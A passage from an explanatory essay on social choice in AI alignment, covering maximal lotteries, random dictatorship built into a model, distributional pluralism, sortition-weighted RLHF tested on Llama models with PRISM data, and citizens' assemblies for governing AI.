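All these rules can miss a good compromise when they use only rankings. In an earlier version of the kidney dispute, both sides rated a points system at 80 out of 100. Random dictatorship never picks it because it is nobody's first choice, and a maximal lottery never picks it because the 60% majority prefers "younger first". Even the Borda count scores "younger first" higher, by 120 points to 100 for every 100 voters.

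Maximal lotteries can also select a single option when everyone would prefer a random draw. Suppose three equal groups each want a chatbot to give a different answer to a controversial question. Each group values its own answer at 1, the other two at 0 and a refusal at 0.1. Two-thirds of people prefer a refusal to any particular answer, so the maximal lottery always selects refusal. But a random draw between the three answers would be worth about 0.33 to everyone. If people valued a refusal at 0.9, refusal would be much better than the draw, but their rankings would be the same.

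*Voting Theory Introduction* (Garrabrant, 2022) is the first in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong that later proposes a remedy called maximal lottery-lotteries. People say how much they value each answer, and lotteries compete alongside single answers, so the three-way draw could beat the refusal. Garrabrant conjectured that such a lottery always exists but hadn't proved it. A later post, *(Geometrically) Maximal Lottery-Lotteries Exist*, attempts a proof for a version of the idea.

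If people sometimes choose inconsistently, their comparisons can reveal something about how much they care, because weak preferences produce more inconsistent choices than strong ones. Halpern and colleagues measure how much welfare each method might lose when it learns from such comparisons. Their measure, **distortion**, is the highest possible average welfare divided by the average welfare the method achieves, in the worst case that fits the comparisons.

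Let η measure how sharply people's choices respond to differences in value. When η is large, the distortion of Nash learning is at most about η/2, and no method can guarantee less if each person contributes one anonymous comparison. For standard RLHF without the penalty, the worst-case distortion is at least about η. Nash learning's guarantee still weakens as η grows, because people who always pick the answer they like better, however slightly, reveal nothing about how strongly they feel.

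### Building the draw into one model

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single AI model can have the same average effect as random dictatorship. Developers therefore don't need to train a separate model for every person and pick one at random, which seems impractical. The proof applies to systems that choose between two options at a time, and it assumes that preferences are linear, meaning that each person scores an option by multiplying its features, such as a patient's years on the waiting list, by fixed weights and adding up the results.

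The system scores options using its own weights. If option A scores higher than option B by *d*, the system chooses A with probability σ(*d*), where σ is the function RLHF uses to turn score differences into probabilities. Designers can easily build in a 60–40 draw for a single question by choosing weights that make *d* about 0.41.

When there are many questions, no single set of weights may match the split of opinion on every one. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore summarise a system by its **impact**, a list of numbers that measures how far its choices favour each feature overall. The impact is enough to calculate each person's average benefit. Each person has an ideal impact, and random dictatorship produces the average of these ideals.

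The proof then relies on two facts about impacts. First, a system can achieve any average of achievable impacts, or at least come as close to it as the designers like. Second, except in extreme cases, each achievable impact corresponds to one set of weights. The designers can therefore work back from the average to weights that give everyone the same expected benefit as the draw.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that fitting a model to everyone's pooled ratings has the same average effect as picking a random rater for each question and giving that rater's answer. This is compatible with the claim that RLHF gives the Borda winner almost every time, because the two results concern different stages of training. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a system that chooses each option as often as the fitted scores imply, which roughly preserves the raters' split. Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider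 a model trained further to produce the highest-scoring answer.

Gibbard's theorem covers a wider range of preferences than linear ones. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that when preferences are linear, random dictatorship is no longer the only strategyproof rule, because a majority vote on each question also gives people no reason to lie. Designers who accept these assumptions would need a reason other than strategyproofness to use chance.

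The draw also produces less average benefit than the best possible system. Using people's choices in four areas, the researchers compared an equal-odds random dictatorship with the system that would maximise average benefit. They measured benefit relative to tossing a coin on every question. The last column of the table shows how often a linear model correctly predicted answers left out of its training data.

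| Type of choice | Benefit lost | Average majority lead | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 66 points | 87.8% |
| Language model answers | 26.0% | 60 points | 74.5% |
| Charitable food distribution | 31.0% | 52 points | 79.5% |
| Moral Machine dilemmas | 41.8% | 41 points | 60.1% |

The loss was larger where people were more evenly split. If opinion divides 60–40 and everyone cares equally, always following the majority improves on a coin toss five times as much as the draw does, so the draw loses 80% of that benefit. People in the kidney dataset mostly agreed on which features should count in a patient's favour and differed over how much, so the low figure for kidneys is a poor guide to the conflict between youth and waiting time. The Moral Machine figure is uncertain because a linear model predicted people's answers there only slightly better than guessing.

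In theory, the loss has no upper limit. Suppose one person in 100 would suffer terribly from an option that the other 99 slightly prefer. Random dictatorship picks that option 99% of the time, and a majority vote always picks it. Nothing like this happened in the four datasets. When people's choices were consistent, random dictatorship also spread benefits more evenly than the other methods compared, which may appeal to designers who worry about a permanent minority. Even so, some raters of language model answers did worse than they would have with a coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a system that maximises average benefit while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. That would protect the minority more directly than a draw, but the average benefit falls as the guaranteed minimum rises.

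### Whether a hidden draw is still a lottery

A system with the draw built in never selects a particular person as dictator, and its users don't see a draw. The software still uses random numbers to choose between the options, so it literally holds a lottery each time. Whether this is enough to make the choice fair depends on why a lottery was supposed to be fair.

On Broome's view, a chance partly satisfies a claim, so a patient must really have had the chance, whether or not anyone watched the draw. But Wojtowicz and colleagues guarantee only average benefits across many questions, not the odds on each one. Where opinion splits 60–40, the system might choose the majority's option 75% of the time and make up for it on other questions. A patient who favored the minority's option would then have had a 25% chance of getting it, and the hospital couldn't truthfully tell her that it was 40%.

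Henning's test is whether someone intends the decision to depend on chance. A model built to imitate random dictatorship would pass, while one that ended up with the same odds by accident would fail, even though patients would fare the same under both. This difference is odd if lotteries matter for what they give people. It is less odd if they matter as a way of making decisions, because only the first model's designers decided to settle the conflict by chance.

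The arguments from impartiality and legitimacy depend more on openness. A patient who can't check the odds has to trust the developer. A hospital could also set the software to always give its most probable answer, which would remove the lottery without changing the model. A doctor who disliked a recommendation could ask again, and with a 60–40 system, three requests give a 78% chance of seeing the minority's answer at least once. To make the draw credible, the hospital would have to publish the odds, allow only one draw per case and keep a record that others could check.

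Mathematically, following one randomly drawn person's preferences on every question also has the same expected benefits as drawing a new person for each question. But only repeated draws are open to the checkerboard objection. A system with the draw built in makes a new draw each time, so it can't give designers a single binding draw, even if they think that would be fairer.

### Matching the spread of opinion

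Some researchers want models to reflect the spread of opinion for reasons largely unrelated to fair lotteries. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call a model **distributionally pluralistic** if it is as likely to give each answer as the population it represents. If 60% of the public favour the younger patient, the model should choose the younger patient in 60% of its answers. When each person has one favourite answer, random dictatorship gives the same odds.

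Sorensen and colleagues have a different purpose, though. They mainly have in mind models that simulate a population, for example to test a survey before researchers send it to real people. A model that always gave the majority's answer would be a bad simulation because it would leave out everyone else's. A good simulation would describe the disagreement accurately, but that wouldn't settle it.

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a model that matches a population will express harmful views as often as the population does, unless developers first restrict it to reasonable answers. Random dictatorship has the same flaw, while a maximal lottery gives such a view no chance as long as some other option beats all its rivals. Sorensen and colleagues also note that developers have to decide which population a model should match, which is particularly hard for a chatbot with users all over the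 world, and that any randomness would be a fault in uses that need predictable behaviour.

The paper also describes **Overton pluralism**, in which a model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. For many value conflicts this seems better than a random draw. A chatbot asked about the ethics of abortion can explain several positions in one reply instead of picking one. This isn't possible when the system has to act, as when the hospital has only one kidney to give. Overton pluralism also doesn't settle whether the chatbot should help with a controversial request.

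Sorensen and colleagues present early evidence that standard alignment training makes models less distributionally pluralistic. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar effect, in which training concentrates a model's probability on a few high-scoring answers and amplifies majority views. One response is to train several reward models whose combined choices match the split among raters, then pick at random among the resulting language models. This would preserve variety, which Halpern and colleagues think is especially useful in creative work. But the value of variety does not give a patient a reason to accept losing a random draw for a kidney.

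### Proof and acceptance

Voting theorists study properties they find attractive, such as strategyproofness and majority rule, but the public may care more about other properties. Keren and Teigen think that people want important decisions to rest on reasons that someone can state. None of the theorems about random dictatorship or maximal lotteries includes this as a condition. Mathematically, two procedures with the same odds are the same rule, yet Keren and Teigen's student participants were much more willing to use "a random device" than to "toss a coin". It would take a survey to find out how voters would react to a rule called "random dictatorship".

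The theorems also take as given whose preferences count and how much. Random dictatorship can give kidney patients higher odds of being picked to decide than healthy taxpayers, but Gibbard's theorem holds for any odds, so it can't show which are right. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that developers already set these odds implicitly when they choose who rates a model's answers.

Proofs are more useful for showing which combinations of properties are impossible. With three or more options and no limits on how people rank them, no rule can both follow the majority whenever it has a clear favourite and always reward honest voting. People who want both have to give up one or accept narrower assumptions. Choosing between a maximal lottery and random dictatorship is itself a value conflict, because some people think 51% of the public should get its way and others think it should get a 51% chance.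 The answer may reasonably differ from case to case, since a permanent minority gains more from a random draw than people who lose only occasionally.

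## Choosing by lot the people whose values train the system

Developers who hire people to rate a model's answers are also deciding whose preferences will shape it. They often hire whoever is easy to recruit, which gives some groups more influence than their share of the population would. A better voting rule can't correct this, because it counts only the preferences of the people who took part. Sortition chooses the participants by lot, before their preferences are combined.

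### From invitations to a panel

A health authority that wanted a citizens' panel to write its kidney rule would ideally draw names from the whole population, giving everyone the same chance. But many people decline to serve, so organisers work in two stages, as de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) explain in *Maximally Random Sortition*. They first invite a large random sample, and those who accept form a pool of volunteers. An algorithm then draws the panel from the pool, subject to quotas. For example, organisers might require a panel of 100 to include exactly 50 women and between 20 and 23 people with a college degree.

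In Germany, municipalities hold the population registers, so organisers have to decide which towns to contact before they can send invitations. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) offers algorithms for choosing the towns, designed to keep their number small while sending larger towns at least as many letters as smaller ones.

Suppose the health authority invites 1,000 men and 1,000 women to join a panel of five men and five women, and 80 men and 20 women volunteer. Each male volunteer has a 6.25% chance of selection (5/80), and each female volunteer has a 25% chance (5/20). *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) points out that correcting a skewed pool makes exactly equal chances among volunteers impossible. In this example, though, the quota gives the invited men and women equal chances overall, since five of the 1,000 invited from each group end up on the panel. The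 quota doesn't correct for the absence of people who would never volunteer, so if the 20 women are unusually interested in medicine, the women on the panel will be too.

Real panels have many overlapping quotas, so each volunteer's chance of being selected is harder to work out. A widely used algorithm called Leximin chooses from all possible lotteries over panels that meet the quotas. It makes the lowest chance any volunteer has as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.

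### Making the draw as random as possible

Leximin determines each volunteer's chance of a seat but not who serves with whom. In the example, the authority could divide the men into 16 groups of five and the women into four groups of five, combine these into 16 fixed panels, and draw one. Each man would be on one panel and each woman on four, which gives everyone the right chance. But each group of five men would serve together or not at all, even though about 373 billion different panels would meet the quota.

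De Azevedo and Gölz found that existing algorithms tend to draw from only a few panels. Their alternative, MaxEntropy, gives every panel that meets the quotas the same chance. Organisers can explain it as drawing the required number of volunteers at random, and redrawing until a panel meets all the quotas. Actually doing this would take far too long, so the algorithm uses a faster method with the same odds. It produced a panel within 20 minutes for 78 of 86 real lotteries.

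The extra randomness leaves some volunteers with a lower chance of selection. Across the 47 lotteries in one comparison, the lowest chance any volunteer had averaged 3.4% under MaxEntropy and 8.0% under Leximin. But MaxEntropy's panels contained more varied combinations of characteristics. De Azevedo and Gölz also removed one quota at a time, such as the one for age, and checked how often each algorithm still met it by luck. The older algorithms often could not meet it, because none of the few panels they could draw did. This matters for AI because organisers can't set a quota for every characteristic that affects people's values. A second version of the new algorithm keeps Leximin's selection chances and makes the draw as random as those chances allow, but it is slower and finished in only 48 of the lotteries.

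Quotas also give volunteers a reason to lie. A man in the example who registered as a woman would raise his chance from 6.25% to about 24% (5/21). In larger pools with several quotas, a group of volunteers who lie can raise their chances under Leximin to nearly 100%. De Azevedo and Gölz prove that, under certain assumptions, MaxEntropy limits such gains as far as possible. They plan to offer it on Panelot, a website organisers already use to draw panels.

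Organisers can hold the final draw in public. They publish a numbered list of, say, 1,000 possible panels and pick one with a lottery machine. This would answer the objection to hiding a draw inside a model, at least when the draw is for choosing people.

### Weighting raters by their chance of selection

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) applies sortition to preference-based fine-tuning in two ways. In the **Hard Panel** scheme, developers draw one panel from the people who have rated answers and train the model only on that panel's ratings. In the **Soft Panel** scheme, they keep everyone's ratings but weight them by each rater's chance of being on the panel.

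In the pool of 80 men and 20 women, each man gets a weight of 0.0625 and each woman 0.25, so each woman's ratings count four times as much as each man's. The men have a combined weight of 5, and so do the women. Suppose 56 of the men and four of the women prefer the answer that recommends the younger patient. They make up 60% of the pool, but after the correction they have only 45% of the total weight (56 × 0.0625 + 4 × 0.25 = 4.5 out of 10).

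A Hard Panel is less predictable. About 22% of the panels the authority could draw from this pool would have a majority for the younger patient, and another 29% would split five to five.

Sana and colleagues prove that the two schemes have the same training objective on average. Training tries to reduce a loss, a number that falls as the model's preferences come closer to a rater's. Let *L*_i be the average loss over all of rater *i*'s comparisons, so that people who rated more answers don't count for more. A Hard Panel of *k* people gives the objective

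(1/*k*) × (the sum of *L*_i over the panel's members)

If rater *i* has a chance *p*_i of being on the panel, the average of this over all possible draws is

(1/*k*) × (the sum of *p*_i *L*_i over everyone in the pool)

which is the Soft Panel objective. The proof is about what training aims at, though, and not about the finished models. A model trained on the average objective needn't behave like the average of many models, each trained on a different panel.

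### A test on Llama models

Sana and colleagues tested the schemes on PRISM, a public dataset in which people in several countries chatted with language models and scored competing answers. Unusually, it also records the raters' characteristics. The researchers set quotas to match American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could come within 10% of each target had 145 members.

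They then fine-tuned Meta's 1-, 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models using direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the language model from people's comparisons without a separate reward model. For comparison, they also trained on everyone's unweighted ratings, and on a subset that PRISM's creators had marked as representative of the United States.

The models were scored against 75 principles from an experiment that Anthropic describes in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023). About 1,000 American adults, recruited to be broadly representative, had proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers to each question five times, for a total of 15,000 rankings. In the table, a model earns one point for each of the four other models it beats in a ranking.

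| Training data for the 8-billion-parameter model | Raters | Comparisons | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own American subset | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| Everyone, without weights | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No fine-tuning | None | None | 1.49 |

The order was the same for all three model sizes. The Hard Panel model beat the model trained on everyone's ratings in 61.8% of head-to-head comparisons, while the Soft Panel model did so in only 52.0%. The Soft Panel's lead grew with model size, from 0.04 points to 0.08.

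These results are hard to reconcile with the proof. If the Soft Panel's target is the average of all possible Hard Panels, better representation can't explain why one Hard Panel did so much better than the Soft Panel. Sana and colleagues suggest that the Hard Panel outperformed PRISM's American subset because Leximin protects members of scarce groups and treats similar raters alike. But the Soft Panel uses the same Leximin chances, and it did worse than that subset.

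The researchers trained on only one panel, which may have been a lucky draw. The amount of training may also matter. Every model had the same number of updates, so the Hard Panel model saw each comparison about 20 times on average, while the model trained on everyone's ratings saw each one twice. The researchers also tried shortening the training of the two models with less data, so that all the models had changed by a similar amount. The models' ranking stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly, but the Hard Panel model had still seen each comparison about 12 times.

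Some of the Soft Panel's small lead may come from limiting the influence of prolific raters, which doesn't require sortition. The panel's weights give every rater's comparisons the same total influence before adjusting for selection chances, whereas the unweighted model learned more from people who had rated more answers.

Only 56 of the 145 panel members took part from the United States. The others matched American quotas for things like age and religion but lived elsewhere, and a British churchgoer doesn't necessarily have the values of an American one. GPT-5.2 produced similar rankings when it ranked the same answers again, but nobody checked its rankings against people's. Each question tested a single principle, so the scores are weak evidence of what a model does when two principles conflict.

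A later version, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, adds a second dataset and calls the correction "useful but dataset-dependent". The Soft Panel was more competitive where keeping only one panel's ratings meant discarding a lot of better data. The experiments give developers a reason to check who their raters are, but not yet a reason to expect drawing a single panel to work best.

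### Panels that deliberate

PRISM's raters never discussed their answers with one another. Supporters of citizens' assemblies think discussion is essential, because people's first reactions to a hard question may change once they hear the evidence and other people's reasons. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes such assemblies, argues that ordinary people chosen by lot should help to govern AI. It says AI policy raises political questions that companies, experts and politicians shouldn't answer alone, and that sortition lets people take turns, since not everyone can take part in every decision. The organisation cites a count of almost 600 assemblies around the world by November 2021, on subjects from drug policy to abortion. It says it has no active project on AI.

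Deliberation is slow, and new value questions come up in chatbot conversations every day. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI but was writing for himself, proposed a way around this in *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (2023). His examples of value questions included whether a chatbot should refuse to tell a racist joke and what it should say about abortion. Later systems might have to judge which drugs are safe to approve. Under his proposal, real mini-publics would deliberate on a range of such questions, and developers would train a language model on the records. The model could then simulate a mini-public's deliberation on questions that no real panel had discussed.

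A simulated panel would be cheap enough to use constantly, but it loses part of what sortition offers citizens, which is a chance to serve on a panel where they can refuse to go along with the others or demand more evidence. A simulation could at best predict what a real panel would decide, and checking its predictions would mean convening real panels from time to time.

Researchers were still working on this idea in 2026. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) built a small prototype with juries of simulated PRISM raters, and *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) discussed the difficulties of simulating both the people and their interaction. Lamerton, Sarkar and colleagues write in *EGGROLL-IPO* that the leading companies instead align their models to constitutions and specifications that the companies write themselves. The paper calls this an organisational choice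 rather than a technical necessity.

Most of the newer proposals would put panels outside the companies. Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years after three months of briefings. They would choose three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations and public petitions. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its model on one of the three. The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a global assembly, independent of companies and governments, to decide how fast development should go. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants assemblies included in international negotiations.

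Some panels have already discussed AI as part of a broader subject. The Brussels Times article *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy in call to close political gaps* describes one in which about 150 randomly selected citizens gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democratic life after a three-month process. The Commission said the recommendations would inform its work, but that doesn't oblige it to adopt any of them.

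### Disagreement inside the panel

A panel that represents the public will also reproduce its disagreements. If 60% of people favour the younger patient, about 60 members of a representative panel of 100 will start with that view. Sortition selects the panel, but its members still need a rule for reaching a decision. In the prototype described in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, both the make-up of the jury and the choice of voting rule could substantially change the outcome, especially when jurors' preferences differed widely.

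DemocracyNext hopes that deliberation will reveal common ground that a supermajority can support. This may happen when members find a compromise, such as a points system for kidneys. If they remain split 60–40, however, they fall short of a two-thirds majority, and the existing rule presumably stays in force, which favours those who like it.

Frazier's council would choose three constitutions, so its members would not have to agree on one. But if each member had three votes and the three most popular constitutions won, 51 members who voted alike could choose all three. If each member had one vote, any 26 members who voted alike could guarantee that their favourite was among the three. The companies would then make the final choice.

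In sortition-weighted training, the fine-tuning method settles disagreements between raters heavily in favour of the majority. Suppose a panel splits 60–40 between two answers that the original model was equally likely to give. With the settings that Sana and colleagues used, a model that fitted those ratings perfectly would be about 58 times as likely to give the majority's answer as the minority's. The model would almost never give the minority's answer, even though the minority had seats on the panel. Developers who want a different result have to change the aggregation rule as well as the raters.

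### Whether the losers would accept it

A panel may be easier to accept than a coin toss because its members can give reasons, which most of Keren and Teigen's participants seemed to want. Chance decides only who sits on it. But people on the losing side could still reasonably say that a different panel might have decided differently. In the kidney example, a panel of 25 would go against the public's majority about 15% of the time if nobody changed their mind.

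Polls about AI show that people distrust the usual decision-makers, but not that they would trust a panel. Rose (2026) reports in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that nearly eight in ten Americans think government regulation of AI is urgent. In one survey he cites, respondents trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry to set limits. Neither result concerns citizens chosen by lot, and the preference for experts might count against a panel of ordinary people unless experts advised it.

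Existing assemblies also don't show whether people would accept a randomly chosen panel's decision against their view. Irish assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion led to constitutional changes, but only after referendums open to all voters. Opponents who accepted the result may have been accepting the vote, not the panel. A better test would be to tell some participants that a randomly chosen panel had decided against their view, and others that a parliament or a company had made the same decision. Asking people whether they like the idea of citizens' panels wouldn't be enough, since people can support equal chances in principle but reject a random draw in practice.

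### Whether the public should decide at all

The argument for sortition rests on the assumption that the public should have some control over alignment. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine this assumption by comparing democratic approaches, in which the people affected choose an AI system's rules, with "epistocratic" ones, in which ethics experts choose them.

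Like Gabriel, they separate the choice of rules from the technique that puts them into a model. RLHF can use ratings from a panel of citizens or a panel of philosophers, and either group could write a constitution. So they think Schuster and Kilov are wrong to reject democratic alignment because RLHF isn't democratic.

One argument for democracy is that it gives better results. People may know what is good for them better than experts do, and experts have biases of their own. Large groups can also be more reliable than their members. If each member of a panel of 101 citizens independently has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time. But members who hear the same briefings aren't independent. And if each has a 45% chance of being right, the majority is right about 16% of the time. A vote among 101 experts who were each right 60% of the time would also do better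 than the citizens' vote. Finally, the argument works only if there is a correct answer, and people who turn to democracy because of moral uncertainty may doubt that there is one.

The other argument is about coercion. If an AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its designers object to it, the designers are imposing their values on the user. They might be able to justify this if they could prove that eating meat is wrong. But nobody can settle such questions to everyone's satisfaction, so defenders of democracy hope to justify the rules politically instead, by giving everyone affected a say.

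Steingrüber and Baum concentrate on this argument but list several difficulties with it. A user who can easily switch to another assistant, or go to a shop, isn't really coerced. Experts might justify imposing a rule in their own way, for example because it maximises expected choiceworthiness. Democratic procedures also rest on moral assumptions that some people may reject, such as that votes should be equal. And if designers include only what everyone can agree on, the rules may be too weak to govern an AI system, while strengthening them would bring back the coercion.

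Sortition also leaves most of the people affected without a say. If a panel of 145 were drawn from all American adults, each person's chance of a seat would be less than one in a million. Defenders could answer that the panel's members speak for people like them, or that an equal chance of serving is enough. The second answer depends on the disputed idea that a chance of getting something can partly satisfy a claim to it, and a chance this small is a very weak substitute for a vote.

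Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither experts nor the public may be enough alone, and they suggest combining the two while preventing any one system from becoming unavoidable. Frazier's council roughly follows this approach, since government specialists vet the constitutions, citizens choose among them, and more than one is kept. Having several constitutions would help someone who can switch chatbots much more than a kidney patient, who can't easily move to a hospital whose system follows a different rule.
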